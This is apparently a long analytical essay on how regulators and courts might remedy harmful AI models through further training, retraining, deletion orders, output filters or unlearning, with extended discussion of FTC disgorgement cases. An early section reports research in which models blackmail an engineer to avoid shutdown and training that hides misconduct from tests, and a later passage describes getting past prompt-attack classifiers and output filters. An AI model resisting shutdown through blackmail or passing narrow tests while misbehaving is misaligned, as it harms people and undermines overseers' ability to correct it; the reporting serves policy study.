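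This strongly supports the argument from speed, because it suggests that a developer with a good test for a fault can often reduce that fault within days. However, Anthropic did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and a developer that ships several updates a year needs its corrections to survive the next update. The privacy tests also measure whether a model reveals or uses personal information where it should not, so a model can improve on them while its weights still encode every phone number it has memorised.

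### Corrections that fit only the test

The main objection is that a developer may train a model to behave well only in the situation that caused the complaint. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. In 2025 the company found that models from across the industry, including its own, sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and blackmails him over an affair. The researchers tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4 and measured the average rate of misconduct in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

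The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on answers in which the AI resists the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. The rate at which the model gave in fell much further when the answers also explained the AI's ethical reasons. Finally, they trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

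| Training material | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI resists and gives reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two methods looked equally good on the test scenarios but differed in a separate automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. In that audit, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct, while the model trained on advice performed best. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate rose from about 1%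 to 19%.

Anthropic has seen the same pattern in a product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained the model on dilemmas like those in the test, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from its training, it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the broader methods.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on material close to a test makes misconduct harder to detect without reducing it much in general. For a regulator, this is worse than a correction that visibly fails. If an authority uses a set of prompts to find a fault, orders a correction and then runs the same prompts again, a model trained on similar prompts will pass, and the authority will have lost its best means of finding the fault.

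Anthropic has still not solved this problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, and now puts more of its effort into finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team would have less reason to do this if developers could rely on further training to remove a fault they did not understand.

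OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* shows that training on more distant material does not guarantee a broad effect. The company took a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, another on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one, and a third on neither. It then gave all three the same reasoning training. The copy trained on good examples did best on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On more realistic conversations, the good and bad examples mostly had similar effects, and in tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three copies did not differ significantly overall.

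These results conflict with Anthropic's less than they seem to. The good examples did clearly better than the bad ones on only one conversation test, a blackmail scenario, which is the kind of case that Kutasov and colleagues studied. OpenAI also left out all safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic combined its documents with other training. But nobody could have predicted OpenAI's result from Anthropic's success, and a regulator shouldn't assume that a method that worked for one developer will work for another.

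### How defenders can answer

Defenders of correction can reply that many complaints are narrow, so a narrow fix is enough. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one particular trick for getting round a model's safety rules. They object to doing so when the test is a proxy for a much broader failure. A man whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer needs it to stop saying this about him, however users phrase the question, but he doesn't need the model to become more ethical. That standard is demanding, but developers can test whether a model meets it.

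The studies that document broad faults also suggest how to reduce them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training against a single benchmark did not produce a general improvement, but training against three to five different benchmarks did. Anthropic got better results by teaching reasons and using more varied training material. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that introducing documents about a developer's rules for a model before the usual fine-tuning changes what the model learns from that fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if the earlier documents described different rules.

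A regulator could use these findings without prescribing any training method. It could keep some of its tests secret, design them to cover cases that differ from the original complaint, and accept a correction only if the model also improves on those tests. Some faults would still be missed. Anthropic acknowledges that some are so rare or new that no benchmark exists for them, and even a familiar fault can be missed if nobody tests for it, as sycophancy was at OpenAI.

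The most persuasive reply is that retraining would often do no better against harmful behaviour. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's sycophancy to its post-training. Even after months of work, a new model built on cleaned documents would also have gone through post-training, and with the same rewards it would probably have produced the same flattery. Kutasov and colleagues similarly attribute Anthropic's blackmail problem largely to gaps in the safety training, which let the model fall back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, most likely from science fiction.

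Removing the cause would therefore have meant removing a large part of a literary genre. Anthropic instead added documents about its constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In other runs, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The reply works because nobody can trace the behaviour to a particular set of documents. If the problem is a memorised phone number or a pirated book, the developer may be able to identify the documents responsible, and a new model trained without them then offers something that further training of the old one cannot guarantee.

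## The case for retraining or deleting the model

Other lawyers and regulators argue that a developer should give up a model, rather than repair it, if the developer had no right to use the training data or cannot erase someone's data from the model. The developer could then train a new model without that data. In Europe, people who make this argument base it on the right to erasure and call for retraining. In the United States, the argument rests on the principle that nobody should profit from breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models on that basis.

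### A right to a retrained model

*Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) quotes the boldest version of the European argument, which comes from Juliussen and co-authors. They maintain that a person who asks for full retraining can rely on Article 17 of the GDPR, because it entitles people to erasure and full retraining is the only current method with a proven guarantee that the data has gone. Their case is stronger because Article 17, unlike Article 19, has no exception for disproportionate effort.

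Exact unlearning offers the same guarantee, but only for models that developers prepared for it in advance. If courts accepted the argument, developers would have a strong reason to prepare future models for it.

Grasshoff and colleagues also warn that approximate unlearning can leave traces of the data behind and that developers have no standard way to verify the result. They add that a model's performance tends to fall as its developer unlearns more data, so a method that works for one request may not work for thousands. Training a new model avoids this cumulative damage.

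With retraining, the developer also only has to find a person's data in the training documents, not in the model's weights. Grasshoff and colleagues worry that developers could use the difficulty of searching the weights as a loophole, refusing requests by claiming that they cannot identify anyone in the model. Retraining avoids this problem only if the developer has kept the training documents, which CNIL does not require.

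CNIL's example of the public figure shows that it does not accept an unconditional right to retraining, and other regulators will probably take the same view. The argument from Article 17 is much stronger when the model has memorised sensitive information and the developer's filter keeps failing.

Even a guaranteed removal can expose people. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that an attacker who can query a model before and after unlearning can sometimes work out what the developer removed, even if the unlearning was exact. An attacker can make the same comparison after retraining if the old model is still accessible.

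CNIL and Kota would both have the developer leave the woman's phone number out of its next model, so the practical dispute is whether she can insist that the developer train that model sooner than it otherwise would.

### Keeping the product of unlawful data

Suppose a company obtains millions of face photos by lying to its users and trains a face recognition model on them. If it deletes only the photos when a regulator finds out, it still has the model. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that a company that collects data illegally should not profit from the data or from any algorithm it develops with it. The FTC has called requiring a company to delete such a model algorithmic disgorgement, after disgorgement, an older remedy that makes wrongdoers hand over their gains.

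*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces how the FTC came to this position. In 2019 the agency fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without their parents' consent. Commissioner Rohit Chopra dissented, partly because Google would keep a predictive algorithm that the data had made more valuable. A fine could in theory cancel such a gain, but a regulator would have to calculate the gain first, which it doesn't need to do if it takes the model away.

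Deleting a model also avoids having to put a price on lost privacy. US courts are often reluctant to do this, so people whose data a company has misused may win their case and receive little or nothing. Deletion also stops the model from doing further harm, whereas a company that is only fined can keep using the model, including to help train the next one.

A filter lets the developer keep what it gained. The right remedy is less clear if a developer that pirated an author's books could remove their influence from its model completely. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at the firm Debevoise & Plimpton, ask whether a regulator should destroy the model even then. If the aim is to take away unjust gains, the regulator ought to leave the cleaned model alone, because it no longer draws on the books, although the developer might still owe its past profits. A regulator that wants to deter other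 companies could still have reason to destroy the model.

### The FTC's deletion orders

The FTC first used the remedy in November 2019, against the data analytics company Cambridge Analytica. According to the FTC, the company had harvested personal information from Facebook users while telling them it collected nothing that identified them. It used the data, which covered tens of millions of people, to train algorithms for targeting political and commercial advertising. The FTC ordered the company to destroy the data and everything made with any of it, "including any algorithms or equations".

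The next order, in May 2021, was against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about their control over face recognition, and had kept photos from closed accounts after leading users to believe it would delete them. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos. Within 90 days, the company also had to destroy every model it had developed, even partly, with biometric data from the app's users, and confirm this in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Everalbum had combined its users' faces with publicly available datasets, but the order made no exception for models trained partly on lawful data.

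The third order, in March 2022, concerned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that the companies had collected children's personal information without notifying parents and getting their consent as required, and had kept it longer than necessary. The order required them to delete the data of children under 13 unless the parents agreed to its use, destroy any models developed with that data and pay a $1.5 million penalty.

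In these three cases, each company had obtained or kept data improperly. In December 2023, the FTC brought a case over how a company used a model, accusing the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using a biased face recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as criminals. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos of customers it had used in the programme, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". It also had to tell third parties that had received the data to do the same.

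Other orders followed the same pattern. The latest that Wilf-Townsend lists were against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics in January 2025. But the FTC did not always insist on deletion. Its 2023 order against the camera maker Ring excused the company from any deletion that was "technically infeasible". In the same year, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings and using them to train Alexa, but let it keep the models it had already built. Amazon only had to stop creating or improving models with recordings that it should have deleted.

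None of these orders destroyed a large general-purpose language model. They are also weak precedents, because companies nearly always settle privacy cases with the FTC. As Gesser and colleagues point out, the agency can often get terms in a settlement that a judge might not grant. When Wilf-Townsend's article appeared in 2025, no court had ruled on whether the FTC may order model deletion.

The FTC also had its own reason to favor deletion. In 2021 the Supreme Court held, in *AMG Capital Management*, that the legal provision the agency had used for decades to recover money for consumers did not authorize it to do so. Wilf-Townsend argues that model deletion survives the ruling because it is forward-looking and takes no money. In a review for the online law journal Jotwell, Margot Kaminski suggests that the commissioners who promoted deletion may have been building a replacement for the power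 the agency had lost. That may explain why the FTC used the remedy so often after the ruling, but not why it started, since the Cambridge Analytica order came more than a year earlier.

### Fear of losing the model

Supporters expect deletion orders to change the behaviour of companies that never receive one. In CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool?*, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a former adviser to the FTC, said that large technology companies barely notice fines, because "the data and the models are where the money is". In the same article Ben Winters, then at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggested that a company that cannot show which data went into which model should expect the FTC to make it delete more. That gives companies a reason to keep records from the start.

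The threat of a broader order also discourages developers from trying to avoid the remedy by keeping no records, so that nobody can prove what the model was trained on.

Lawyers have warned companies that they could be ordered to delete models. After the Kurbo order, Gesser and colleagues advised companies to document the data behind their important models, check their right to use it and look into models they buy from others. They also suggested planning for the loss of a model, since the FTC allowed 90 days or less for destruction. This advice shows that the threat had reached companies' legal departments, but not that anyone collected less data as a result. Developers of large language models kept training on legally disputed web text, perhaps because they doubted that any authority would destroy such a large product.

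Companies now have more reason to doubt that the FTC will order deletion. On 30 March 2026 FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the agency might abandon them. Meador was describing how people see the remedy, not announcing a policy, but the threat of deletion deters companies less once they suspect that the regulator won't carry it out.

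The FTC would rather regain its power to recover money. In April, its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to the Senate said it would pursue privacy violations "while promoting data-driven innovation" and repeated its request for a law that would let it obtain refunds for consumers and make wrongdoers return their profits. Such a law would answer much of the argument from unjust gain without destroying anything, but it would not stop a model from continuing to reveal the data of the people who complained.

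### One unlawful blog post

Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion deters companies and prevents further harm, but objects to the wording of the orders. The orders cover any model that a company developed "in whole or in part" with unlawful data. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company must delete the whole model if it used any unlawful data to develop it.

The rule can produce absurd results for a large language model. The complete works of Shakespeare contain 884,647 words, or about 1.18 million tokens. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so Shakespeare would be about 0.000009% of the total. Wilf-Townsend's most extreme example is a single unlawful 500-word blog post, about one part in 20 billion. Either would be enough to require destroying the model, even though it could write code and translate documents just as well without them.

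Courts that order disgorgement take only the profit that the wrong caused. If unlawful data contributed almost nothing to a company's model, the company would have almost nothing to hand over, so the name "disgorgement" doesn't justify deleting the model.

The danger is greater when private parties ask for deletion, because they have no duty to consider the public interest. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times asked for the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its work. US copyright law allows a court to order the destruction of objects "by means of which" someone can make unlawful copies, which could include a model that reproduces newspaper stories. The court does not have to order this, and would normally first weigh the hardship to both sides and the public interest. But if courts ordered deletion even when the harm was small, anyone with a small valid claim could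 threaten a developer's main asset and demand a settlement far larger than their loss.

Wilf-Townsend proposes that a judge first estimate roughly what the model is worth and how much of that value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate. Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum would probably still have lost their models under this test, because both seem to have built specialised tools largely on unlawful data. If the unlawful data contributed little, the judge should ask whether the developer knew it was breaking the law, how much harm the model will continue to cause and whether a milder order would be enough.

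For these harder cases Wilf-Townsend borrows from property law. If a landowner unknowingly puts up a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land, and removing it would be expensive, courts usually let it stand but may make the owner pay for the strip of land. A developer that relied on a supplier's assurances about a dataset could likewise plead ignorance, but one that knowingly downloaded pirated books might lose its model under this test, even if the books were a small part of the training data.

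The milder orders include filters, further fine-tuning and a compulsory licence, under which the developer would pay the rights holder whenever the model produced something sufficiently like the protected work. A licence would let the developer choose the technique and give it a financial reason to choose an effective one. But a court would first have to decide how similar an output must be to require payment, and then find a reliable way to count such outputs. Wilf-Townsend admits that deletion may sometimes be preferable because it is easier to administer.

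Kaminski objects in Jotwell that the proposed test, by requiring an estimate of how much of a model's value comes from unlawful data, brings back the valuation problems that deletion was supposed to avoid. The objection is fair in borderline cases, such as a general model that a company has fine-tuned on a small but valuable set of unlawful data. It matters less in extreme cases, where a rough estimate is enough to show, for example, that one novel did not make GPT-4 valuable.

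A harder problem for the test is whether to count claimants individually or together. Each author's work can look negligible among trillions of tokens, but the work of all the authors in a training set may account for much of what the model can do. The erasure requests to OpenAI raised the same difficulty. Wilf-Townsend recognises this, suggests that courts deal with such claims together in group litigation, and accepts that deletion might be justified if a developer had infringed copyright in huge portions of its training data. The Shakespeare calculation is therefore a good argument against deleting a model over one small claim, but it has little force against a class action on behalf of most of the authors in the training set.

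### When the model's use is the problem

Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, argues that regulators have given one name to two remedies. Deletion based on data responds to wrongdoing in how a model was made, as in the Everalbum case, and rests on the principle that nobody should keep unlawful gains. Deletion based on use responds to harm a model causes in service, even if the developer made it lawfully. The right analogy for this second remedy is a product recall, which protects the public from a dangerous product without requiring proof that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

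Lee thinks deletion is often a poor remedy for harmful use. A recall is usually the most severe of several measures, starting with warnings and minor repairs, so a regulator can match the measure to the danger. Deletion has no milder forms. It can also penalise the wrong company, because one firm may collect the data, another train the model and hundreds more build products on it. Destroying a model that many businesses rely on punishes customers who did nothing wrong, and may have little effect on the firm that misused it. Lee would still allow deletion when the offence is egregious or the potential harm is great.

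The Rite Aid order shows that a deletion requirement can miss the model that caused the harm. Rite Aid had obtained its face recognition system from another company. The order required Rite Aid to destroy models derived from its customers' images, but, as Lee points out, the model that had misidentified people was not necessarily one of them. If the supplier had trained that model on other faces, the deletion clause did not cover it.

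The same reasoning applies to the sycophantic GPT-4o. As far as is known, nobody obtained the training data for that update by deceit, and restoring the previous version removed the fault within days. An order to destroy the model would not have protected users any further. If a model is too dangerous to stay in service, an authority can use its recall powers, which do not depend on where the data came from.

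### Putting deletion into statute

Jevan Hutson, whose hopes for unlearning appear in the case for correction, is also one of the strongest defenders of deletion. In the conference draft *America's Next "Stop Model!"*, Hutson and Winters (2022) concede that it is partly true to call deletion a blunt hammer, but reply that it has to be blunt because it is meant to destroy the incentive to collect as much data as possible and worry about the law later. A remedy that took only the measurable gain from each violation would leave that incentive largely intact, since a company that was never caught would keep everything.

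This is a reasonable argument for making the penalty larger than the gain, and Wilf-Townsend agrees that regulators may need to do so when they miss many offenders. But catching one offender in ten supports a penalty of about ten times the gain, not one that could be a million times larger because the offender's model is valuable for other reasons.

Hutson and Winters want state and federal lawmakers to write deletion into law, so that companies cannot challenge the FTC's authority to order it. They link this to wider privacy rules, including limits on data collection, audits and a duty to record where data comes from. The case for a statute has become stronger since then. Meador's remark suggests how quickly the remedy could disappear if it depends on a few commissioners' preferences. The record-keeping rules would also help a regulator prove its case, even if it never ordered deletion.

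A statute would be a good place to answer the complaint about proportion, provided it limits the use of deletion. Lawmakers could reserve deletion for models that owe most of their value to unlawful data, or for developers that knew the data was unlawful. The European Data Protection Board already applies a similar limit, accepting an order to erase an unlawfully trained model only if the order is proportionate.

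The published version of Hutson and Winters's article, *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (2024), argues that businesses should have to delete their models for causing "algorithmic harm", not only for using unlawful data. This directly conflicts with Lee, who has the better argument where a repair would protect people just as well. *Forget Me Not?* (2026), which Hutson wrote with Jay Conrad and Cedric Whitney, also leaves room for repairs. It describes unlearning as a "vital new tool" for privacy, but also as a "site of contestation".

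## The case for controlling outputs and uses instead

Some researchers think governance should focus on a model's outputs and uses rather than on changes to its weights, which is how correction and retraining are usually judged. They argue that a model does most of its harm through its answers and what people do with them. Rules should therefore specify which outputs and uses are unacceptable, and developers should be expected to make reasonable efforts to prevent them.

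Bogen and colleagues make the fullest argument for this view in a paper they revised in October 2025. Its 37 authors include computer scientists and lawyers. They acknowledge that methods for suppressing outputs are "necessarily imperfect", but they show that even perfect removal would fail to achieve much of what policymakers want from it.

### What there is to remove

Someone who wants information out of a model first has to say what that information is. Bogen and colleagues distinguish three targets:

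- Observed information is anything the training data literally contains, such as a sentence that gives Susan's phone number, or every document that mentions Susan.
- Latent information appears in no document, but a model can derive it. If one text mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia that day.
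- Higher-order concepts are larger abstractions and skills that a model forms from many pieces of information, such as Spiderman, Cubism, toxicity or mathematical reasoning.

They admit that the line between latent information and higher-order concepts is somewhat arbitrary. For a regulator, it matters more whether the information is in a document, because a developer can delete only what the dataset contains, and only before training. Carlos's case would be easy if the dataset held only those two texts, but among trillions of tokens, many combinations of texts may lead to the same inference. Most of those texts will look harmless on their own, and some, like Susan's address, will be about other people.

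Even observed information can be hard to find. In *Technologist Roundtable*, their report on the Future of Privacy Forum's July 2025 meeting, Gray and Smith (2025) note that people write the same address in many ways, and a developer has to find each version. A developer could train a classifier to find every passage from the first Harry Potter book, but doing so for every copyrighted book may not be feasible. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a woman's request that a developer remove pictures of her includes family photos, or photos in which she is only in the background.

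### Why removal doesn't make the answers safe

Keeping offending data out of training does not guarantee that a model's outputs will be acceptable. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so the training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. When a user types "Mickey Mouse", it still produces a picture that a court might find too similar to Disney's character, because the model learned what Mickey looks like from people's own photographs, such as those taken at Disney World.

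A developer could remove those photographs too. To remove Spiderman this way, it might have to delete pictures of people in Halloween costumes, then comic books, then spiders and the colours red and blue. Bogen and colleagues argue that any stopping point is hard to justify. The character stays in the model if the developer deletes too little, and each further deletion removes more material that nobody objected to.

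The example is convincing for famous characters, but much less so for a private person's phone number. A retrained model could still guess the woman's number by chance, but even with the right area code, the other seven digits of a US number allow up to ten million combinations, and nothing in the remaining data would link the right one to her name. Removal therefore works well for arbitrary facts, which a model can't derive from anything else, but badly for facts that follow from other facts.

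A person's health can often be inferred from other facts. Suppose a developer retrains a model without any of a man's data, and a user then enters the man's address and some demographic details. The model has learned from many similar people, so it may infer his diagnosis. He loses privacy even though the developer removed all his data, and a wrong guess could also harm him. Bogen and colleagues use this case to show that a model is distinct from its outputs, which also depend on what the user supplies.

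Users can also put removed information back. If a developer leaves a dangerous research paper out of the training data, someone can paste the paper into a prompt, and a capable model can then reason about it much as if the paper had been in its training data. Ilia Shumailov and other researchers have called this "ununlearning". A chatbot with web search might even fetch the paper without the user supplying it. Secrecy is a smaller concern when a user pastes in the paper, because that user already has it. The danger is that the model explains the paper to someone who could not have understood it alone.

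The case for controlling outputs and uses is strongest against promises to remove dangerous knowledge completely. A developer can leave out the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but Bogen and colleagues point out that high-school chemistry is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules. Few people would want a model that knows no chemistry. Still, the *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed that removal can make misuse considerably harder without making it impossible, and a regulator may reasonably accept that.

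Removing information can also unintentionally damage a model's other abilities. The experts in Gray and Smith's summary warned that unlearning facts about bioweapons may make a model worse at science, or even at writing essays. Bogen and colleagues warn that suppression can have similar side effects, since a filter against Spiderman may also block a parody, which copyright law often allows, or another superhero in similar colours.

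### Harmless answers, harmful uses

Some outputs cause harm only because of how people use them. A chatbot can write an email asking a customer to confirm their delivery address, which either a shop or a fraudster might send. No filter can distinguish the two uses from the text alone, because it is identical. Bogen and colleagues compare generative AI to the personal computer, which people can use to commit fraud or to write a Broadway musical. They conclude that methods that act on a model or its outputs cannot control what people do afterwards.

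Whether an output is lawful can also depend on how it is used. In the United States, someone who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse and keeps it to themselves is unlikely to be liable for copyright infringement, but someone who sells it may be. A developer that tried to enforce copyright law inside the model would have to know in advance what each user intended to do with the output.

It can make more sense to restrict the company using a system than to correct the system itself. When the FTC acted against Rite Aid for wrongly flagging customers with facial recognition, it ordered deletions and also banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years. Unlike the deletion clause, the ban applied no matter which company had built the system, so it protected customers more reliably.

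But Rite Aid is a large company with known premises and lawyers, so the FTC can reach it easily. An anonymous user who wants help with a pathogen is much harder to reach, and the harm may be done before the police find them. For such users, the developer is often the only party that can intervene in time, so controlling uses can't replace controlling the model and its outputs.

### Reasonable best efforts

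If no method can guarantee what a model will output, a law that demands a guarantee either goes unenforced or makes large models illegal. Bogen and colleagues therefore ask judges and policymakers to set reasonable expectations of what developers can achieve and to judge developers by whether they made reasonable best efforts. They expect unlearning research to progress but doubt it will ever deliver full compliance.

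They also want policymakers to be clear about their goal before choosing a method. A filter may be enough if the aim is to stop users from seeing certain training data, but it won't satisfy a statute that requires the developer to remove that data. How someone got the information out should also matter, since a chatbot that reveals an address in reply to an ordinary question is worse than one that does so only under a sophisticated attack. For privacy, they suggest that regulators could measure a developer's success by how hard the information is to extract afterwards, for example through red teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards.

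European law already accepts something similar for search engines. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when someone had a right to be forgotten, Google had to remove the relevant links from searches for that person's name on its European versions. Where necessary, it also had to prevent users in the EU from reaching those links through such a search, or "at the very least, seriously discourage" them from doing so. Google did not have to remove the links from every version worldwide, and the ruling did not necessarily require it to delete the information from its storage.

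This is a useful precedent because the court accepted a measure that a determined user could get round. But a fact is harder to hide than a link, which has one address, so Google can check whether it still appears. A chatbot can express the same fact in more ways than its developer can check.

The phrase "reasonable best efforts" also doesn't specify how often a model may still reveal the information, or how skilled an attacker the developer must be able to stop. CNIL appears to want more, since it expects filters to be robust against circumvention. Some of the authors worked for Google, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient standard. Regulators therefore have a reason to define the standard themselves, though not to reject the technical argument, which anyone can test on CommonCanvas.

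Bogen and colleagues allow an exception for prohibited material such as images of child sexual abuse. A developer may have to remove such material from the training set and retrain, even if the model never outputs anything like it. They add that this would still not be enough, because a model can generate images that resemble ones it was never trained on.

The exception is hard to confine to such extreme material because it rests on the idea that the developer should never have used the images. People whose photos or books a developer took unlawfully can make the same argument. Bogen and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that suppressing outputs might not be a relevant remedy when a person's complaint is that a developer used their data without consent. Much of the case for deletion therefore still holds despite the case for output control.

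### What this means for privacy law

*Forget Me Not?* accepts most of this technical criticism but takes a stricter view of the law. It treats filters as a way to reduce risk, not as erasure. If a regulator interprets the right to erasure literally, only exact unlearning or another method with a strong guarantee will comply.

The article suggests that regulators can still order a developer to use a filter, provided the order describes it as output control and not as deletion. The developer should also document tests of what the model can still reveal. The distinction matters because a woman who hears that a company has erased her phone number will reasonably assume that it is gone. If the company has only blocked it, she needs to know that she still depends on the filter.

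*Forget Me Not?* also considers how a reasonable-effort standard might work for erasure requests. A regulator might accept a small remaining risk if the developer used the best available methods and the model no longer predictably outputs the person's data. If the model still outputs the person's exact home address, the regulator would probably find a violation, however hard the developer had tried. This standard protects the person better than a test of effort alone, which a diligent developer could pass even if its methods didn't work.

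For more serious cases, the article recommends layered safeguards. A developer would use exact or certified unlearning for legally significant removals and filters for everyday protection. If it could not meet its obligations in time, it would have to delete part or all of the model. A settlement clause could require a company to remove the data if feasible and otherwise delete the model, which would encourage companies to prepare for unlearning.

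That clause would be harsh on existing large language models. The article itself acknowledges that unlearning may be more theoretical than practical for the largest models. If so, removal would be infeasible in most cases, and a company could lose its whole model over a small amount of unlawful data, which the article elsewhere calls disproportionate. For sensitive data, the EU's Digital Omnibus would instead fall back on protecting the outputs. A settlement could avoid the problem by using Wilf-Townsend's test and allowing a filter where the unlawful data contributed little.

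### How far filters can be trusted

The experts at the July 2025 meeting agreed that developers were not routinely using exact or approximate unlearning, and that most relied on suppression filters instead. Gray and Smith's summary of the meeting is useful evidence of what developers were doing, but it is not independent support for the theory in the paper by Bogen and colleagues, because two of the four academics at the meeting, A. Feder Cooper and Ken Ziyu Liu, had also worked on that paper.

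Developers have good reasons to filter a model's outputs instead of retraining it. They can deploy a new filter quickly, improve it without changing the model and adapt it to a particular field, such as medical records. Retraining can deal only with statements the model has memorised, but a filter can also block those it made up or found on a website, such as a claim that a man is a murderer.

The most common objection is that people can get round filters. *Forget Me Not?* cites 2025 tests in which Hackett and colleagues bypassed several commercial safeguards, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard, with methods such as inserting extra characters into the text. Those products detect attacks in users' prompts, not personal data in answers, so the results don't directly apply to output filters. But a filter that detects phone numbers has a similar weakness if a user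 can get the model to write the digits as words.

Defenders can reply that a filter doesn't have to stop everyone. Most users won't try to trick a chatbot into revealing a stranger's phone number, so a filter that works for ordinary questions prevents most of the exposure. This is a good answer when the harm grows with the number of people who see the information, as it does with a false accusation. It is a poor answer for a woman with a stalker, because the stalker is the person most likely to try to get around the filter, and for dangerous knowledge, because one success may be enough to cause a disaster.

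Filters also block lawful outputs by mistake. A block on a person's name can affect everyone who shares it. Copyright is particularly difficult, because courts decide whether two works are too similar by subjective tests that software can't apply reliably. Bogen and colleagues note that copying a colour scheme may be a problem with one work but not with another. A narrower filter will block fewer lawful answers but miss more unlawful ones.

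A filter has to hold what it blocks, so victims may also have to give a company the material they want blocked. Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves so that it could find and remove copies from its network. Some victims may agree to this, but it is an odd request to make of someone who objects to a company holding their data.

At least one expert at the July 2025 meeting raised a more fundamental objection, arguing that people should care about what a model stores even if it doesn't routinely output it. A defender of filtering might answer that a number stored in the weights harms nobody while the filter works, and that the developer probably has the original web page on its servers anyway. But because the filter is part of a service and separate from the weights, the developer has to install it again in every new product that uses the model and keep it working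 for as long as the model is in use. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model without the filter.

The data can also spread to other models. Developers often train a smaller model on a larger one's answers (distillation), and other companies build products on top of existing models. *Forget Me Not?* argues that an order should cover these models too, and require the company to list them and repair or retrain each one. A filter on the original chatbot doesn't stop a smaller model that has already learned the same fact from revealing it.

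Output control fails most clearly with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the developer's filter. Defenders of output control can fairly reply that retraining doesn't reach those copies either, since releasing a new version leaves the old one on other people's computers. This is a reason to remove data before the weights are published, while the developer still has the only copy. A regulator that accepts a filter for a model on a company's own servers should therefore not assume it will be enough if the company later releases the weights.

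## Does unlearning remove private or dangerous knowledge?

Unlike a filter, unlearning changes the model's weights, so any protection it gives stays with the model wherever it is run. It aims to achieve the result of retraining through brief extra training, after which the model should behave as if it had never seen certain data. If this worked, the developer could keep its model and the woman's phone number would still be gone from the weights, so defenders of correction and of retraining would have much less to argue about.

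As of December 2026, approximate unlearning has mostly failed to remove private or dangerous knowledge from AI models. It can stop a model from revealing information in ordinary use, sometimes with little damage to its other knowledge. But researchers who looked for the supposedly forgotten information have repeatedly found much of it still in the model.

### A definition of success

An unlearned model should resemble one trained without the forget set. Even two training runs on the same documents produce different weights, because they start from different random weights. The definition therefore compares how likely unlearning and training without the forget set are to produce a model with a given property.

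Marino and colleagues use a version borrowed from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a result can reveal about one person's data. Retraining on the retain set produces a model R. Unlearning starts from the existing model and produces a model U. The unlearning method meets the (ε, δ) standard if two inequalities hold for every set B of possible models:

P(U is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(R is in B) + δ

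P(R is in B) ≤ e^ε × P(U is in B) + δ

The unlearned model must be almost exactly as likely as a retrained one to have any given property. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference.

Suppose B contains every model that answers a question about the woman with her phone number. A retrained model might produce the number by luck, say with a probability of one in ten million. If ε is 0.1 and δ is one in a million, the first inequality limits the unlearned model's probability to at most 1.105 in ten million plus one in a million, or about 1.1 in a million. The second inequality prevents the method from removing too much. A retrained model would write normally about other people who share the woman's name, so the unlearned model must be almost as likely to do so.

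The unlearning is exact if ε and δ are both zero. Otherwise it is approximate, and the guarantee weakens as either number grows.

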